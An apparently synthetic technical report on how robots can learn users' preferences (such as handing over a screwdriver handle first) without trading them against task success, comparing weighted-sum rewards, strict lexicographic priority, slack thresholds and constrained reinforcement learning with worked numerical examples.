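# Learning Human Preferences for Robot Behaviour Without Trading Them Against Task Success

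## Task success, preferences and rewards in robot learning

Preference learning in robotics is the study of how a robot can learn how a particular person wants a task done, and then do it that way. It draws on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns behaviour that earns a high numerical score, and on planning, in which a program chooses a sequence of actions before the robot moves. A robot in a home or factory can usually finish a job in many ways, and people differ in which they prefer.

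In *Text2Interaction* (Thumm, Agia and colleagues, 2024), a robot arm picks up a screwdriver from a desk and hands it to a person, who wants the handle to point towards them. Task success means achieving the requested goal, whatever the manner, so the robot succeeds if the person ends up holding the screwdriver, even if it offered the blade first. The direction of the handle is a preference, a way of doing the task that a user wants but that the task itself does not require.

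Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *LIBERO-PeRM*, a set of simulated household tasks for testing robots. They define a preference as a restriction on how the robot reaches a goal that leaves the goal unchanged, and they score task success and preference satisfaction separately. The robot model π0.5 completed every task that came with a preference about how to carry out a skill, such as which way to turn a mug's handle, but its preference satisfaction was 25%.

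Task success and preference satisfaction are harder to separate than in the screwdriver example when a preference determines which object the robot should use. In the benchmark, for example, a user who likes to protect table surfaces should get their mug on a coaster. With preferences of this kind, π0.5's task success fell to 19%, and each of the six models tested had identical scores for task success and preference satisfaction.

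### The basic terms

In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022), a robot's state at any moment includes the positions of its joints and of the objects around it. An action is what the robot does next, for instance moving a joint at a certain speed. A trajectory is the sequence of states in one run of the task, often with the actions included. A policy is the rule, often a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to what it does. Many recent policies, including π0.5, are vision-language-action models, which are general policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements.

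A reward is a number given to behaviour, and training or planning searches for the behaviour with the highest total. Mehta and Losey give the example of a robot that attaches a leg to a chair. If states with the leg upright have a higher reward than states with the leg tilted, the robot will look for a path that keeps the leg vertical. They define the task by its reward, so the robot succeeds by maximising it. This definition is convenient, but it doesn't separate what the task requires from what a person would merely like.

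Feasibility is whether the robot can physically carry out an action or plan. Thumm and colleagues give each step a 1 if it is feasible and a 0 if it isn't, and a plan passes only if every step does. Feasibility is close to task success but not the same, because a robot may be able to carry a screwdriver to the wrong person. It can stand in for success only when the steps of the plan lead to the goal.

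In planning, a hard constraint is a condition that every accepted plan must meet, while a soft constraint is one that a plan should meet but may break for a penalty. *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints* (Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a cleaning robot. Picking up all the small objects from the floor is a hard constraint, while the order in which the robot picks them up and where it puts each one are soft. For a robot that helps a cook, passing the ingredients the recipe requires is a hard constraint, and how often it opens the kitchen cupboards is a soft one. Narcomey and colleagues point out that designers often know the hard constraints in advance and can leave them fixed, whereas the soft ones vary from user to user and even over time.

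### Preferences about the plan, the motion and the control

Thumm and colleagues sort preferences by the layer of the robot's software that they affect. Task-plan preferences concern which steps the robot takes, such as fetching the screwdriver first and then the screws. Motion preferences concern the path and the final pose, and include the request about the handle. Control preferences concern how fast, soft or precise the movement is.

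Control preferences are constrained by the safety controller, a layer that checks or limits the robot's motion whatever the planner or policy commands. In a trial with 18 people, Thumm and colleagues offered three settings of this layer, each faster and more reactive than the one before. Half the participants chose the middle setting and half the fastest, and a third said they felt strongly about the choice. But 16 of the 18 had previous experience in robotics, so the result may not hold for people new to robots.

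Other researchers divide the levels differently. Li and colleagues treat the orientation of a mug's handle as part of a skill and a request to speed up as a motion preference, though Thumm and colleagues would call the latter control. The important comparison between methods is which levels each can affect. For example, a planner that only orders the steps can't choose the handle's orientation.

### How a robot finds out what a person wants

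The most common source of information in this literature is the pairwise comparison, in which a user sees two robot behaviours and says which is better. Narcomey and colleagues cite evidence that non-experts find it easier to answer such questions accurately than to give a good demonstration. However, each answer carries little information. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, an overview of one laboratory's work, Bıyık warns that a robot may need many more comparisons than demonstrations. Choosing each question by how much information its answer should provide made learning about ten times more data-efficient than earlier methods.

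An answer can also be ambiguous. Narcomey and colleagues imagine a user comparing two runs. In one, the robot closes the cupboards and serves the snacks before the dishes, and in the other it does neither. A user who picks the first run may care about the cupboards, the serving order or both, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

In a demonstration, a person performs the whole task through the robot, by guiding its arm by hand or operating it remotely. Each demonstration gives the robot a lot of information at once, but collecting them takes a lot of effort. According to Bıyık, the standard way of adapting a general robot model requires hundreds of high-quality demonstrations per task.

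A correction takes less effort, because the person lets the robot work and steps in only to change part of the motion. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) assume that a correction is better than what the robot was about to do, but may still fall short of what the person would like best. On this basis, they turned 876 corrections from 120 people into pairwise comparisons. They also used the timing of the intervention, on the hypothesis that the person had seen the robot's behaviour getting worse until then. Comparisons from the corrected motion were particularly good for inferring the person's goal, and those from the motion before the intervention were good for forecasting corrections.

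Corrections, like comparisons, are ambiguous. Someone who pushes the arm away from a laptop may also change its height and speed, and any of these changes could be the one they intended. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, avoid this ambiguity by keeping the robot's motion fixed while the person rearranges the scene, so only the moved object can explain the correction.

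Users can also tell the robot what they prefer, in speech or in writing. Bıyık reports that learning from verbal feedback took almost half the time of learning from comparisons, because the user has to watch only one trajectory. However, Thumm and colleagues found that their system struggled mainly with requests that people can interpret in several ways, such as placing an object as far left on the table as possible.

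### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn comparisons into a reward, researchers need an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The usual one, taken from statistics, gives each item a positive worth, and the chance that an item wins a comparison is its worth divided by the sum of the two worths. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo proposed this model for chess in 1929. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) traces his interest in such comparisons to tests of taste and smell, where people judge more easily if they face few samples at a time.

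For robots the items are trajectories, or segments of them, and the worth of each is the exponential of its total reward R. Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025), in *FLoRA*, use it in this form:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Suppose a user compares handle-first and blade-first handovers of the screwdriver and picks handle first in 8 cases out of 10. The odds are 4 to 1, so the formula fits if the two rewards differ by the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. If the blade-first handover has a reward of 0, the handle-first one has a reward of 1.39. Now suppose the user also prefers a slow handle-first handover to the original one in 3 cases out of 4. The slow version's reward is higher by the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10, which brings it to 2.48. The model then predicts that the user would choose the slow handle-first version over the blade-first one about 92%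 of the time, even though the user never compared those two. Training a neural network follows the same principle, adjusting the rewards until the predicted choices match the recorded ones as closely as possible.

Only differences between rewards matter, since adding ten to every trajectory's total changes no prediction. The size of a difference reflects how consistently the user chooses. If the user picked handle first every time, the best-fitting difference would grow without limit. So we can't infer from the difference of 1.39 how much risk of dropping the screwdriver the user would accept to get it handle first, unless the user has compared those outcomes as well.

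The model can also mislead when the answers come from more than one person. Bradley reworks a small test in which two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. One judge's choices gave the first diet a worth of 0.05, the lowest of the three, and the other's gave it 0.53, the highest. Pooling their answers gave it 0.25, which doesn't reflect either judge's preferences.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, replaced the score that a learning system normally receives from its environment with a reward inferred from human comparisons. A human overseer compared trajectory segments, and the system learned to maximise the inferred reward. That single reward has to represent everything the overseer cares about, including both whether the system completes the task and how it does so.

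### The complaint about a single score

In two 2024 papers, researchers objected to using a weighted sum, in which the preference reward is multiplied by a chosen weight and added to the task reward. Narcomey and colleagues wrote that modelling preferences as a single scalar function "confounds" what the robot must do with what the user would merely like. Thumm and colleagues objected to treating preferences as an additional reward because someone then has to balance task success against user satisfaction by hand.

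The two objections are related but distinct. Thumm and colleagues object to the labour of finding a good weight, so a method that found one automatically would partly answer them. It would not answer Narcomey and colleagues, who see a missing ingredient and an open cupboard as different kinds of fault, however they are weighted against each other.

### No reward model versus no trade-off

This complaint is different from another line of work that is described as reward-free. The usual procedure fits a reward to comparisons, then trains a policy to maximise that reward while staying close to a reference policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips fitting the reward. For the best policy under the usual procedure, an action's reward depends on how much more likely the action is under that policy than under the reference policy. Researchers can therefore substitute this relation into the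 Bradley-Terry formula and train the policy directly on the comparisons.

*FlowPRO*, a method for training real robots, has no separate reward model, but a reward remains implicit in the policy. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the method reward-free, although much of its mathematics serves to keep this implicit reward from drifting. Its comparison pairs come from operators who see the robot going wrong, rewind it and demonstrate the right behaviour. The pairs do not record whether the operator stepped in to rescue the task or to improve how the robot performed it.

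A clearer case is *GRAPE*, by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), which trains a vision-language-action model on pairs of better and worse trajectories. It ranks trajectories by a weighted sum of three terms: the logarithm of the probability that the policy assigns to the trajectory, a score for objectives such as safety or efficiency, and a 1 or 0 for task success. The weights determine how much success counts. Because the logarithm has no lower limit, a successful trajectory with a very low probability can rank below a failed one as long as the probability term has any weight. *GRAPE* therefore still trades task success against the other terms, even though it uses no learned reward model.

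This report is about learning preferences without trading them against task success, which doesn't require giving up rewards. A robot could keep a learned reward for preferences and use it only to choose among plans that do equally well on the task. *Hierarchical Task Model Predictive Control for Sequential Mobile Manipulation Tasks* (2026) describes the standard way to compute such an ordering, which is to optimise the most important objective first, then optimise the next under a constraint that preserves the first result.

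The main approaches differ in how far they prevent preferences from being traded against task success. A weighted sum allows the trade, and the central problem becomes choosing the weight. Strict priority compares options on task success first and on preference only among the best of them, so that, as *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes it, the smallest gain in the first objective outranks a large gain in the second. Thumm and colleagues maximise the joint probability that a plan is feasible and satisfies the user, using preference functions that estimate the probability that an action satisfies the user's preference. Narcomey and colleagues give a planner the task as a goal that every plan must reach, and the preferences as soft constraints. Marta and colleagues start with a robot that can already do the task and train a small addition to its reward, leaving the original parameters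 unchanged. Li and colleagues test the most direct approach, which states the preference in words alongside the task and relies on the policy to follow both.

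## Preferences as part of the reward, and the weight this requires

Under a weighted sum, a robot might get 1 point for delivering the screwdriver and w points for presenting the handle first, where w is the weight. With a weight of 0.1, presenting the handle first earns a tenth as much as delivering the screwdriver. With a weight of 2, it earns twice as much, so a robot that presents the handle first and then drops the screwdriver scores higher than one that delivers it blade first.

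Most robots have to balance more than two objectives. Researchers usually describe a trajectory by its features, which are measurable quantities such as its length or its distance from a person, then multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization*, note that this is the common way to model what users want from a robot, partly because the linear form allows efficient algorithms for both planning and learning.

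### The case for a single reward

The main argument for a single reward is that people do make trades of this kind. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of users who want a household robot to fold the laundry faster, even if the folds are less neat. Someone might also accept a handover success rate of 98% instead of 99% if the robot stopped reaching across their face. A reward can represent that trade, but a rule that always puts success first can't.

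A single score can also reflect how far a behaviour departs from a preference. A reward can penalise a handle that points 90 degrees away from the user more heavily than one that points 10 degrees away. It can also rank a prompt handover at an awkward angle against a slow one at the right angle, which a list of yes-or-no conditions can't do without further rules.

Nor does anyone have to set the weights by hand if a user's own choices can supply them.

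### Learning the weights by asking questions

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard approach. The robot starts with a belief, a probability for each possible set of weights. After each comparison, it uses a choice model like Bradley-Terry to raise the probability of the weights that predicted the user's choice and lower the probability of the others.

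A robot carrying coffee across a desk might consider only two possibilities: the user mainly wants the cup kept away from the laptop, or they mainly want a short path. In the first case, the user will choose a detour over the direct path 80% of the time, and in the second, 20% of the time. The robot starts by treating the two as equally likely. If the user chooses the detour once, the probability of the first rises to 80%, and if they choose it again, to about 94%.

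Some questions teach the robot much more than others. If all the possible weights predict the same answer, the robot learns nothing by asking. A question is also useless if the user can't tell the options apart, as in Bıyık and colleagues' example of whether an autonomous car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. In active querying, the robot chooses questions to avoid these problems. Bıyık and colleagues look for questions that separate the possible weights but are still easy for the user to answer.

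*CRED*, a recent example, samples several sets of weights from the current belief and works out the best trajectory for each. It also searches for a scene in which the trajectories would reveal the most, for instance by moving the objects on a simulated table or changing a street from grass to gravel. In a study, 25 people each answered six comparisons per task, and Tung and colleagues then measured the correlation between the learned reward and the true one. For carrying a cup over a cluttered table, the median correlation was 0.97, against 0.75 and 0.51 for two other methods, though the difference between 0.97 and 0.75 was not statistically significant. For a delivery robot choosing a route, the median was 0.78, against 0.57 and 0.38.

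The researchers assigned the true reward in this study. In the delivery task, every unit of distance carried a penalty of 1, plus 5 on asphalt or 0.1 on paved streets. If all distances use the same unit, the robot should accept a paved detour up to about five and a half times as long as the asphalt it avoids. Participants heard the reward described only in words, so some of the remaining error may come from the instructions. Still, six answers were enough to recover a fairly good approximation of these detailed trade-offs.

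However, the features in these two tasks covered path length, terrain and the objects under the cup, and none recorded whether the robot completed the delivery. *CRED* therefore learned how users trade one aspect of the robot's behaviour against another, but not how much task success they would give up for behaviour they like.

### The same weight in two scenes

Suppose a planner has three plans to choose from. For each plan, it estimates the probability of success, Q, and the probability of satisfying the user's preference, F. It then picks the plan with the highest Q + wF. The numbers below are illustrative and assume that plan C, the compromise, is the right choice in both scenes.

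| Scene | Plan | Q | F | Score if w = 0.9 | Score if w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.04 | 1.10 |
| 1 | B | 0.15 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 1.62 |
| 1 | C | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.06 | 1.30 |
| 2 | A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.35 | 1.65 |
| 2 | B | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.53 |
| 2 | C | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.34 | 1.70 |

In scene 1, C scores higher than A if 0.70 + 0.40w > 0.95 + 0.10w, so w must be above about 0.83. C scores higher than B only if w is below about 0.95. In scene 2, the same calculation requires w to be between 1 and 2. These ranges don't overlap, so no single weight makes C score highest in both scenes.

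If a designer tunes the weight to 0.9 in scene 1 and reuses it in scene 2, the planner picks plan A, which is reasonable. Reusing a weight of 1.5 from scene 2 in scene 1 is a worse mistake, because the planner then picks plan B, which fails 85% of the time. Equal weighting (w = 1) doesn't help either, because the planner still picks B in scene 1.

Choosing C in both scenes is inconsistent only if we assume the user trades success for preference at a fixed rate. Choosing C over A in scene 2 means giving up 10 points of success for 10 points of preference. Choosing C over B in scene 1 means refusing to give up 55 points of success for 58 points of preference. No fixed rate produces both choices, but they are sensible for someone who minds a fall in success from 70% to 15% more, point for point, than a fall from 90% to 80%.

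Part of the problem is that the sum gives full credit for a pleasing manner even when the task fails, which raises Plan B's reward. A designer could keep a single reward but give credit for the manner only when the robot also succeeds, which leads towards the product of the two probabilities.

Adding up scores over several steps makes the problem worse. With equal weights, a three-step plan with F at 0.9 throughout and an impossible last step, so that Q is 1, 1 and 0, totals 4.7. A plan with three certain steps and F at 0.5 throughout totals only 4.5, so the planner chooses the plan that can't work. Thumm and colleagues used an equally weighted sum like this as one of the baselines for their method. Their comparison is therefore evidence against equal weights, but it doesn't show how well a tuned or learned weight would have done.

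### A learned weight in an unfamiliar layout

*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) introduced DemPref, which starts with a demonstration and then refines the reward with comparisons. Fifteen people taught a robot arm to reach a goal while avoiding a block and keeping its hand low. Reaching the goal was one feature of the reward among several, so the robot had to learn how much weight to give it. The robot then used the learned weights in a new scene.

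Each participant used two systems. The baseline, inverse reinforcement learning, inferred a reward from five demonstrations alone. DemPref used one demonstration and the answers to 15 preference questions. Palan and colleagues chose these amounts so that both systems would learn about equally well from a simulated user. They then trained a policy on each learned reward in simulation and showed participants three runs on the real arm, in a different layout from the one used for teaching.

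Participants rated the DemPref robot as better at the task and preferred DemPref for future training. They didn't find it significantly easier to use, and several complained that it took about 45 seconds to generate each question.

The baseline robot often didn't try to reach for the goal. Palan and colleagues found that in several of these cases the learned reward gave too much weight to avoiding collisions. In a test layout where the block stood closer to the robot than it had during teaching, the penalty for going near the block exceeded the reward for reaching the goal, so the robot got the highest total reward by staying away.

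The robot sacrificed the task to a secondary concern even though no one had set these weights by hand. Many participants struggled to steer the arm from a keyboard, so the study isn't a clean test of demonstrations against comparisons. DemPref suffered much less from the problem, but Palan and colleagues left a rigorous test of its robustness to later work. They also expected the baseline to improve with better features and more varied training layouts.

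### Plans that no weight can select

If plan C in scene 1 instead had a success chance of 0.50 and a preference probability of 0.50, it would need a weight above 1.125 to score higher than A and below about 0.73 to score higher than B. No weight meets both conditions, so the planner would never choose C.

Plotting each plan as a point, with Q on the horizontal axis and F on the vertical one, shows why. For a given weight, plans with the same score lie on a straight line, and the highest-scoring plan is the last point this line touches as it slides up and to the right. That point is always on the upper-right edge of the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around all the points. Here that edge runs straight from A to B. At a success chance of 0.50 its height is about 0.595, so the new C lies below it. The original C lay above the line from A to B, but only by 0.025,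 so only a narrow range of weights selected it.

A robot that picked A 44% of the time and B 56% of the time would have an average success chance of 0.50 and an average preference probability of 0.595. A weighted sum rates this lottery above C at any positive weight. But on each occasion, the user gets either a robot that will probably ignore their preference or one that will probably fail.

The new C is still Pareto-optimal: no other available plan is at least as good on both counts and better on one. Wilde and colleagues show the same gap in a simple path-planning problem, where a robot has to get past two obstacles while keeping its path short and staying clear of them. A weighted sum finds only a small part of the Pareto-optimal paths and misses some of the compromises in between, whatever the weights. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026)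 makes the same objection and keeps a whole set of Pareto-optimal trajectories during the search, from which someone must then choose.

Wilde and colleagues propose a weighted maximum instead. It scores each plan by its largest weighted shortfall, plus a small term to break ties. If we measure shortfalls from 1 and weight them equally, the new C has a largest shortfall of 0.50, compared with 0.90 for A and 0.85 for B, so the planner picks C. The rule also picks the original C in both scenes. With suitable weights, a weighted maximum can pick any Pareto-optimal plan.

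However, finding the best path through a graph under this rule is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Wilde and colleagues offer a faster algorithm, but it may miss the best path. The rule also still needs weights, which have to come from a user's answers.

### What comparisons between successful runs leave out

Suppose a user values a run at aS + bM, where S is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 otherwise, and M is 1 if the robot's manner matches the preference and 0 otherwise. The expected value of a plan is then aQ + bF, and the weight in the table above is w = b/a.

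Under the Bradley-Terry model, the user's choice between two runs depends only on the difference in value:

a(S₁ − S₂) + b(M₁ − M₂)

If both runs succeed, S₁ − S₂ is zero, so a has no effect on the predicted choice. The user who chose handle first 8 times out of 10 still has a b of about 1.39, but every value of a fits those answers equally well. If a is 10, w is about 0.14 and the robot picks plan A in scene 1. If a is 1, w is about 1.39 and the robot picks plan B.

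Collecting more comparisons of the same kind improves the estimate of b but leaves a as uncertain as before. A learning system may still output a value for a, but that value comes from its starting assumptions or from other data. This is an identification problem, meaning that the answers fit several explanations and collecting more of the same data can't show which is correct.

The difficulty applies to any feature on which two options agree. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, built a system that detects which features a person neglected in their demonstrations and asks about them. It can also explain which feature to focus on. In simulation, the targeted questions improved the behaviour chosen by the learned reward by 13% on average after five questions, and by up to 30.8% in one setting. In a study with 12 people, who answered ten questions for each of two tasks,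 both the targeted questions and the explanations helped.

But when the simulated person had neglected a single feature, the results with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. Merker and colleagues attribute the decline to answers that focused on that feature and gave no information about how to balance it against the others. One participant also wasn't "sure how much to prioritize [the feature] over the other factors."

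### Putting failures into the comparisons

A natural way to get the weight from users is to show them some failures. Suppose a user compares a successful blade-first handover with a failed attempt in which the robot presented the handle correctly. If they pick the successful one 9 times out of 10, a − b is the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.20. With b at 1.39, a is 3.58 and w is about 0.39.

This works less well if the user picks the successful run every time, as many people would. The best-fitting a then grows without limit and w shrinks towards zero. The answers show that the user wouldn't swap a certain success for a certain failure, but not whether the user would accept a 90% chance of success instead of 95%. To find out, the robot would have to ask about risks, but a video of a single run doesn't show how probable its outcome was. Answers about risk may also be unreliable. Bıyık and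 colleagues cite evidence that people seek or avoid risk depending on what they stand to gain or lose, even when this leads to worse decisions.

Failures are still useful for teaching a reward model what success looks like. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared three general reward models with human judgements of real robot runs. The models ranked 72% to 77% of pairs as people did for picking up and placing objects, and 52% to 62% for tool use. Guessing would give 50%. In one test, the robot knocked a lid into a bowl it was supposed to avoid, and all three models still gave the run high rewards.

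Tian and colleagues blame the shortage of failures in the training data. When they gave one of the models videos of failed runs as examples, its accuracy on simple tasks rose by about 8%. Adding scores for each moment of the failed runs raised accuracy by about 10% even on the hardest tasks. Written descriptions of failures made little difference, so it seems someone has to record actual failures.

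A robot has to carry out each failed run in real time, at some risk to the hardware and to people nearby, and someone has to reset the scene afterwards. Merker and colleagues used simulation in their user study for this reason. Running arbitrary trajectories on a real arm is unsafe without a filter, and a filter would remove the unacceptable behaviour that the reward model needs in its training data.

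Shared data can reduce the amount of labelling needed. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) contains 124,354 robot trajectories that cover diverse failures across 85 tasks. In five tasks, policies trained with a reward based on this data did better than those rewarded for task completion alone. *Robometer* (2026) avoids some of the labelling by contrasting unlabelled failures with successful demonstrations. But if the contrast always ranks success above failure, the model can learn from it only that a is positive. People largely agree on what counts as dropping a screwdriver, so researchers can learn that from pooled data. They differ in how much risk of a drop they would accept to be handed the screwdriver handle first, and so far these datasets don't measure that.

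### Weights that change with the user or the scene

A robot can learn a preference without learning how much weight to give it. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), a robot learns which side effects people object to, such as breaking a vase on the way to a goal. It chooses when to ask for feedback and what kind to request, such as an approval or a correction. The method then combines the learned penalty with the task reward in a weighted sum, but someone still has to choose the two weights, which are "fixed, tunable" numbers.

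Much of the work from 2026 makes the weights an input to the policy. In *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026), a single policy for humanoid robots receives a list of weights along with its observations, and changing the list changes the behaviour. Researchers in this area often call the list a preference. According to *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026), such a policy can adapt to any linear set of weights without retraining, even partway through a task.

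This makes a bad weight much easier to correct, but someone still has to find a better one. *PROMO* (2026), which concerns four-legged robots, questions whether learning a broad range of trade-offs is enough to make the weights useful as controls. A user who can change the weights may not know which values will keep the robot reliable. *PCHC* (2026) offers some protection by keeping the task reward separate from the objectives that the user weights. The user can then change the balance between those objectives without directly reducing the weight on the task reward, although training still combines the task reward and the objectives into one signal.

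The weights can also depend on the situation. In *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a second network adjusts the weights as the state of a four-legged robot changes. It updates them less often than the main policy acts, and training penalises abrupt changes. A system like this could in principle use a weight of 0.9 in scene 1 and 1.5 in scene 2, and pick C both times. But as long as the robot maximises a weighted sum, it still couldn't reach the version of C below the edge of the convex hull. The system also needs a way to learn which weight suits which scene. A robot can measure whether a stacked load stays in place or falls, but a user's satisfaction is harder to observe.

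*Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) gets this information from language. The system combines a user's feedback with a description of the surroundings, turns the result into behaviour rules, and converts those rules into weights for a navigation policy. The user never has to choose a number, which addresses much of the complaint about manual balancing. But if someone asks the robot to keep further away from them in corridors without saying how much delay they would accept, the system has to choose that part of the trade-off itself.

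## Putting the task strictly first

Under strict priority, the robot uses the preference only to break ties between behaviours that do the task equally well, so there is no need to set a rate of exchange between success and preference. Tripathi (2023), in *Breaking the Tie*, gives the example of someone who can buy coffee on the way to work at either of two shops. The shops sell the same things at the same prices and are equally far away, but one plays loud music in the morning, so a person who wants a calm morning picks the other.

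Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order, because dictionaries sort words the same way. To compare two lists of numbers, we find the first place where they differ and prefer the list with the better number there. If we write each plan as its probability of success followed by its probability of satisfying the preference, (0.95, 0.10) beats (0.94, 0.98). The lists can be longer, for example with safety first, then the task, then the preference.

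### Spare joints

Strict priority has a long history in robot control. In *Task-Priority Based Redundancy Control of Robot Manipulators*, Nakamura, Hanafusa and Yoshikawa (1987) divided an arm's job into subtasks ranked by priority. The arm performs lower-priority subtasks using only the freedom of movement that the higher-priority ones leave.

Placing a robot's hand at a given position and angle uses six degrees of freedom. An arm with seven joints has one to spare, so its elbow can swing while its hand stays still. Engineers call these spare movements the null space of the task. *Coloring Between the Lines* (Silver, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) extends the term to the set of plans that meet a planner's constraints.

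Suppose a robot's base slides along a rail and its arm extends in the same direction. The hand's speed is the sum of the two speeds. To move the hand at 10 cm per second with the least joint movement, the base and the arm each move at 5. A user who dislikes a moving base would rather have 0 and 10. Subtracting 5 from the base and adding 5 to the arm gives them that without changing the hand's speed at all. The general formula is:

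joint speeds = J⁺v + (I − J⁺J)z

Here v is the required velocity of the hand, and the matrix J converts joint speeds into hand velocity. J⁺ is the pseudoinverse of J, which gives the smallest joint speeds that produce v, and I is the identity matrix. The vector z is any joint movement someone wants to add, and the bracket removes the part of z that would change the hand's velocity. In the example, z is −10 for the base and 0 for the arm, and the bracket turns it into −5 and +5.

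The priority is exact here because many different joint movements produce the same hand movement. How much room this leaves for preferences depends on how the designer defines the task. If a handover fixes only the hand's position, a seven-joint arm has four degrees of freedom left, which is enough to turn the screwdriver's handle towards the user. If the handover also fixes the hand's angle, the arm can do little more than move its elbow.

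Someone also has to supply the order of priority. *Learning Stack-of-Tasks Management for Redundant Robots* (2025) describes an algorithm that learns the order from a user-supplied cost function. The function penalised collisions more than missing the target pose, so obstacle avoidance moved to the top within two or three generations of the search. This order is sensible, but it came from a set of relative penalties, which are much like the weights that the order was meant to replace.

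### Allowing some slack

Unlike joint movements, two estimated success rates almost never tie exactly, so under strict priority the user's preference would almost never affect the choice. In scene 1 of the two-scene table, plan A succeeds 95% of the time and plan C 70%, so strict priority picks A. It would still pick A if C succeeded 94.9% of the time and always pleased the user.

The usual fix is to allow some slack, d, in the success rate. The planner accepts every plan whose success rate is within d of the best available, then picks the accepted plan with the highest preference probability. In scene 1, plan C qualifies once d reaches 0.25, and plan B, which usually fails, qualifies at 0.80. In scene 2, C qualifies at 0.10 and B at 0.80. Any slack from 0.25 to just under 0.80 lets the planner pick C in both scenes, which no single weight does. A slack between 0.45 and 0.80 also lets it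 pick the version of C with both probabilities at 0.50, which no weight can select.

However, a slack limits how much success the user can lose, regardless of how much preference they gain in return. Suppose plan C in scene 1 had a preference probability of only 0.11. With a slack of 0.25, the planner would still choose it over A, giving up 25 points of success for 1 point of preference. A weighted sum would make that choice only if the weight on preference were above 25. Within the slack, any gain in preference outranks any loss of success, which effectively reverses the order of priority.

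The choice can also depend on a plan that the robot doesn't use. Suppose the slack is 0.30 and the only plans are the original plan C and a plan X with a success rate of 0.50 and a preference probability of 0.90. X's success rate is within 0.30 of C's, and the planner chooses X. If plan A becomes available, the cutoff rises to 0.65 and excludes X, so the planner switches to C.

Someone still has to choose d. In Tripathi's example, this means deciding how long a detour to the quieter coffee shop can be before the preference becomes unreasonable. Tripathi bases the limit on the best policy for the task. That policy's results vary from run to run, and its worst-case performance determines how far a preference may reduce task performance.

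This avoids picking a number by hand, but it makes the slack depend on how unpredictable the task is, which may have little to do with what the user would accept. It also needs a finely graded measure of performance. If a run scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, the worst run of a policy that succeeds 95% of the time is a failure, so the limit would allow anything.

### Learning in order of priority

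Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, applied a similar filter to a learning system's individual actions. One of their algorithms keeps a separate forecast of future reward for each objective. In every state, it discards the actions whose forecast for the first objective is more than a small tolerance below the best, then filters the remaining actions on the second objective, and so on.

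Skalse and colleagues proved that this converges to a policy that respects the strict order, provided that the tolerance is smaller than the smallest gap between the values of any two actions. In general, nobody can know that gap in advance. With a larger tolerance, small concessions can add up to a loss on the first objective of as much as the tolerance divided by 1 − γ. Here γ is the discount factor, the share of its value that a reward keeps when it arrives one step later. With a tolerance of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 1, so the guarantee doesn't rule out losing the full value of a task worth 1.

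They tested their algorithms in three simulated environments with safety as the first objective and performance as the second. In a grid with unsafe squares, the algorithm described above was the safest, but it earned no reward because it mostly stayed near the start. Two other versions, which adjust the policy directly, were about as safe as two competing methods and earned more reward than either.

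At a busy road junction, every algorithm incurred about the same collision cost as a random driver, but still learned to earn more reward for reaching its destination. Skalse and colleagues count this as failing gracefully. I'm not sure that description would suit a household robot, which might learn to present a screwdriver handle first without ever learning to hold it securely.

In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) criticise the earlier methods as heuristics without theoretical guarantees, some of which fail to reach the goal. The proof by Skalse and colleagues doesn't fully address this criticism, since it covers only tolerances too small to allow a real concession.

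### Constraints and Lagrange multipliers

Constrained reinforcement learning usually sets a fixed minimum instead of a margin below the best. The robot maximises the preference probability F, subject to a success rate Q of at least c. The standard method converts this into a single score:

F + λ(Q − c)

The number λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm improves the policy for the current value of λ, then raises λ if the success rate is below c and lowers λ if it is above c. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), λ changes more slowly than the policy and rises until the policy meets the constraint.

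The multiplier λ is a weight on task success, the inverse of the weight w on preference, but the algorithm sets it. Once training has settled, λ measures how sensitive the best achievable result is to the level of the constraint, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains. If λ settles at 2, lowering the required success rate by one percentage point would raise the achievable preference probability by about two percentage points.

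*Constraints as Rewards* (2025) takes this further by setting the ordinary reward to zero and expressing every objective as a constraint, so that training finds all the weights. The designer chooses thresholds instead. A threshold like "succeed at least 90% of the time" is easier to understand than a weight, but choosing it requires some knowledge of what is possible. If no plan in a cluttered room succeeds more than 80% of the time, none will meet that threshold. With a slack measured from the best available plan, at least that plan always qualifies.

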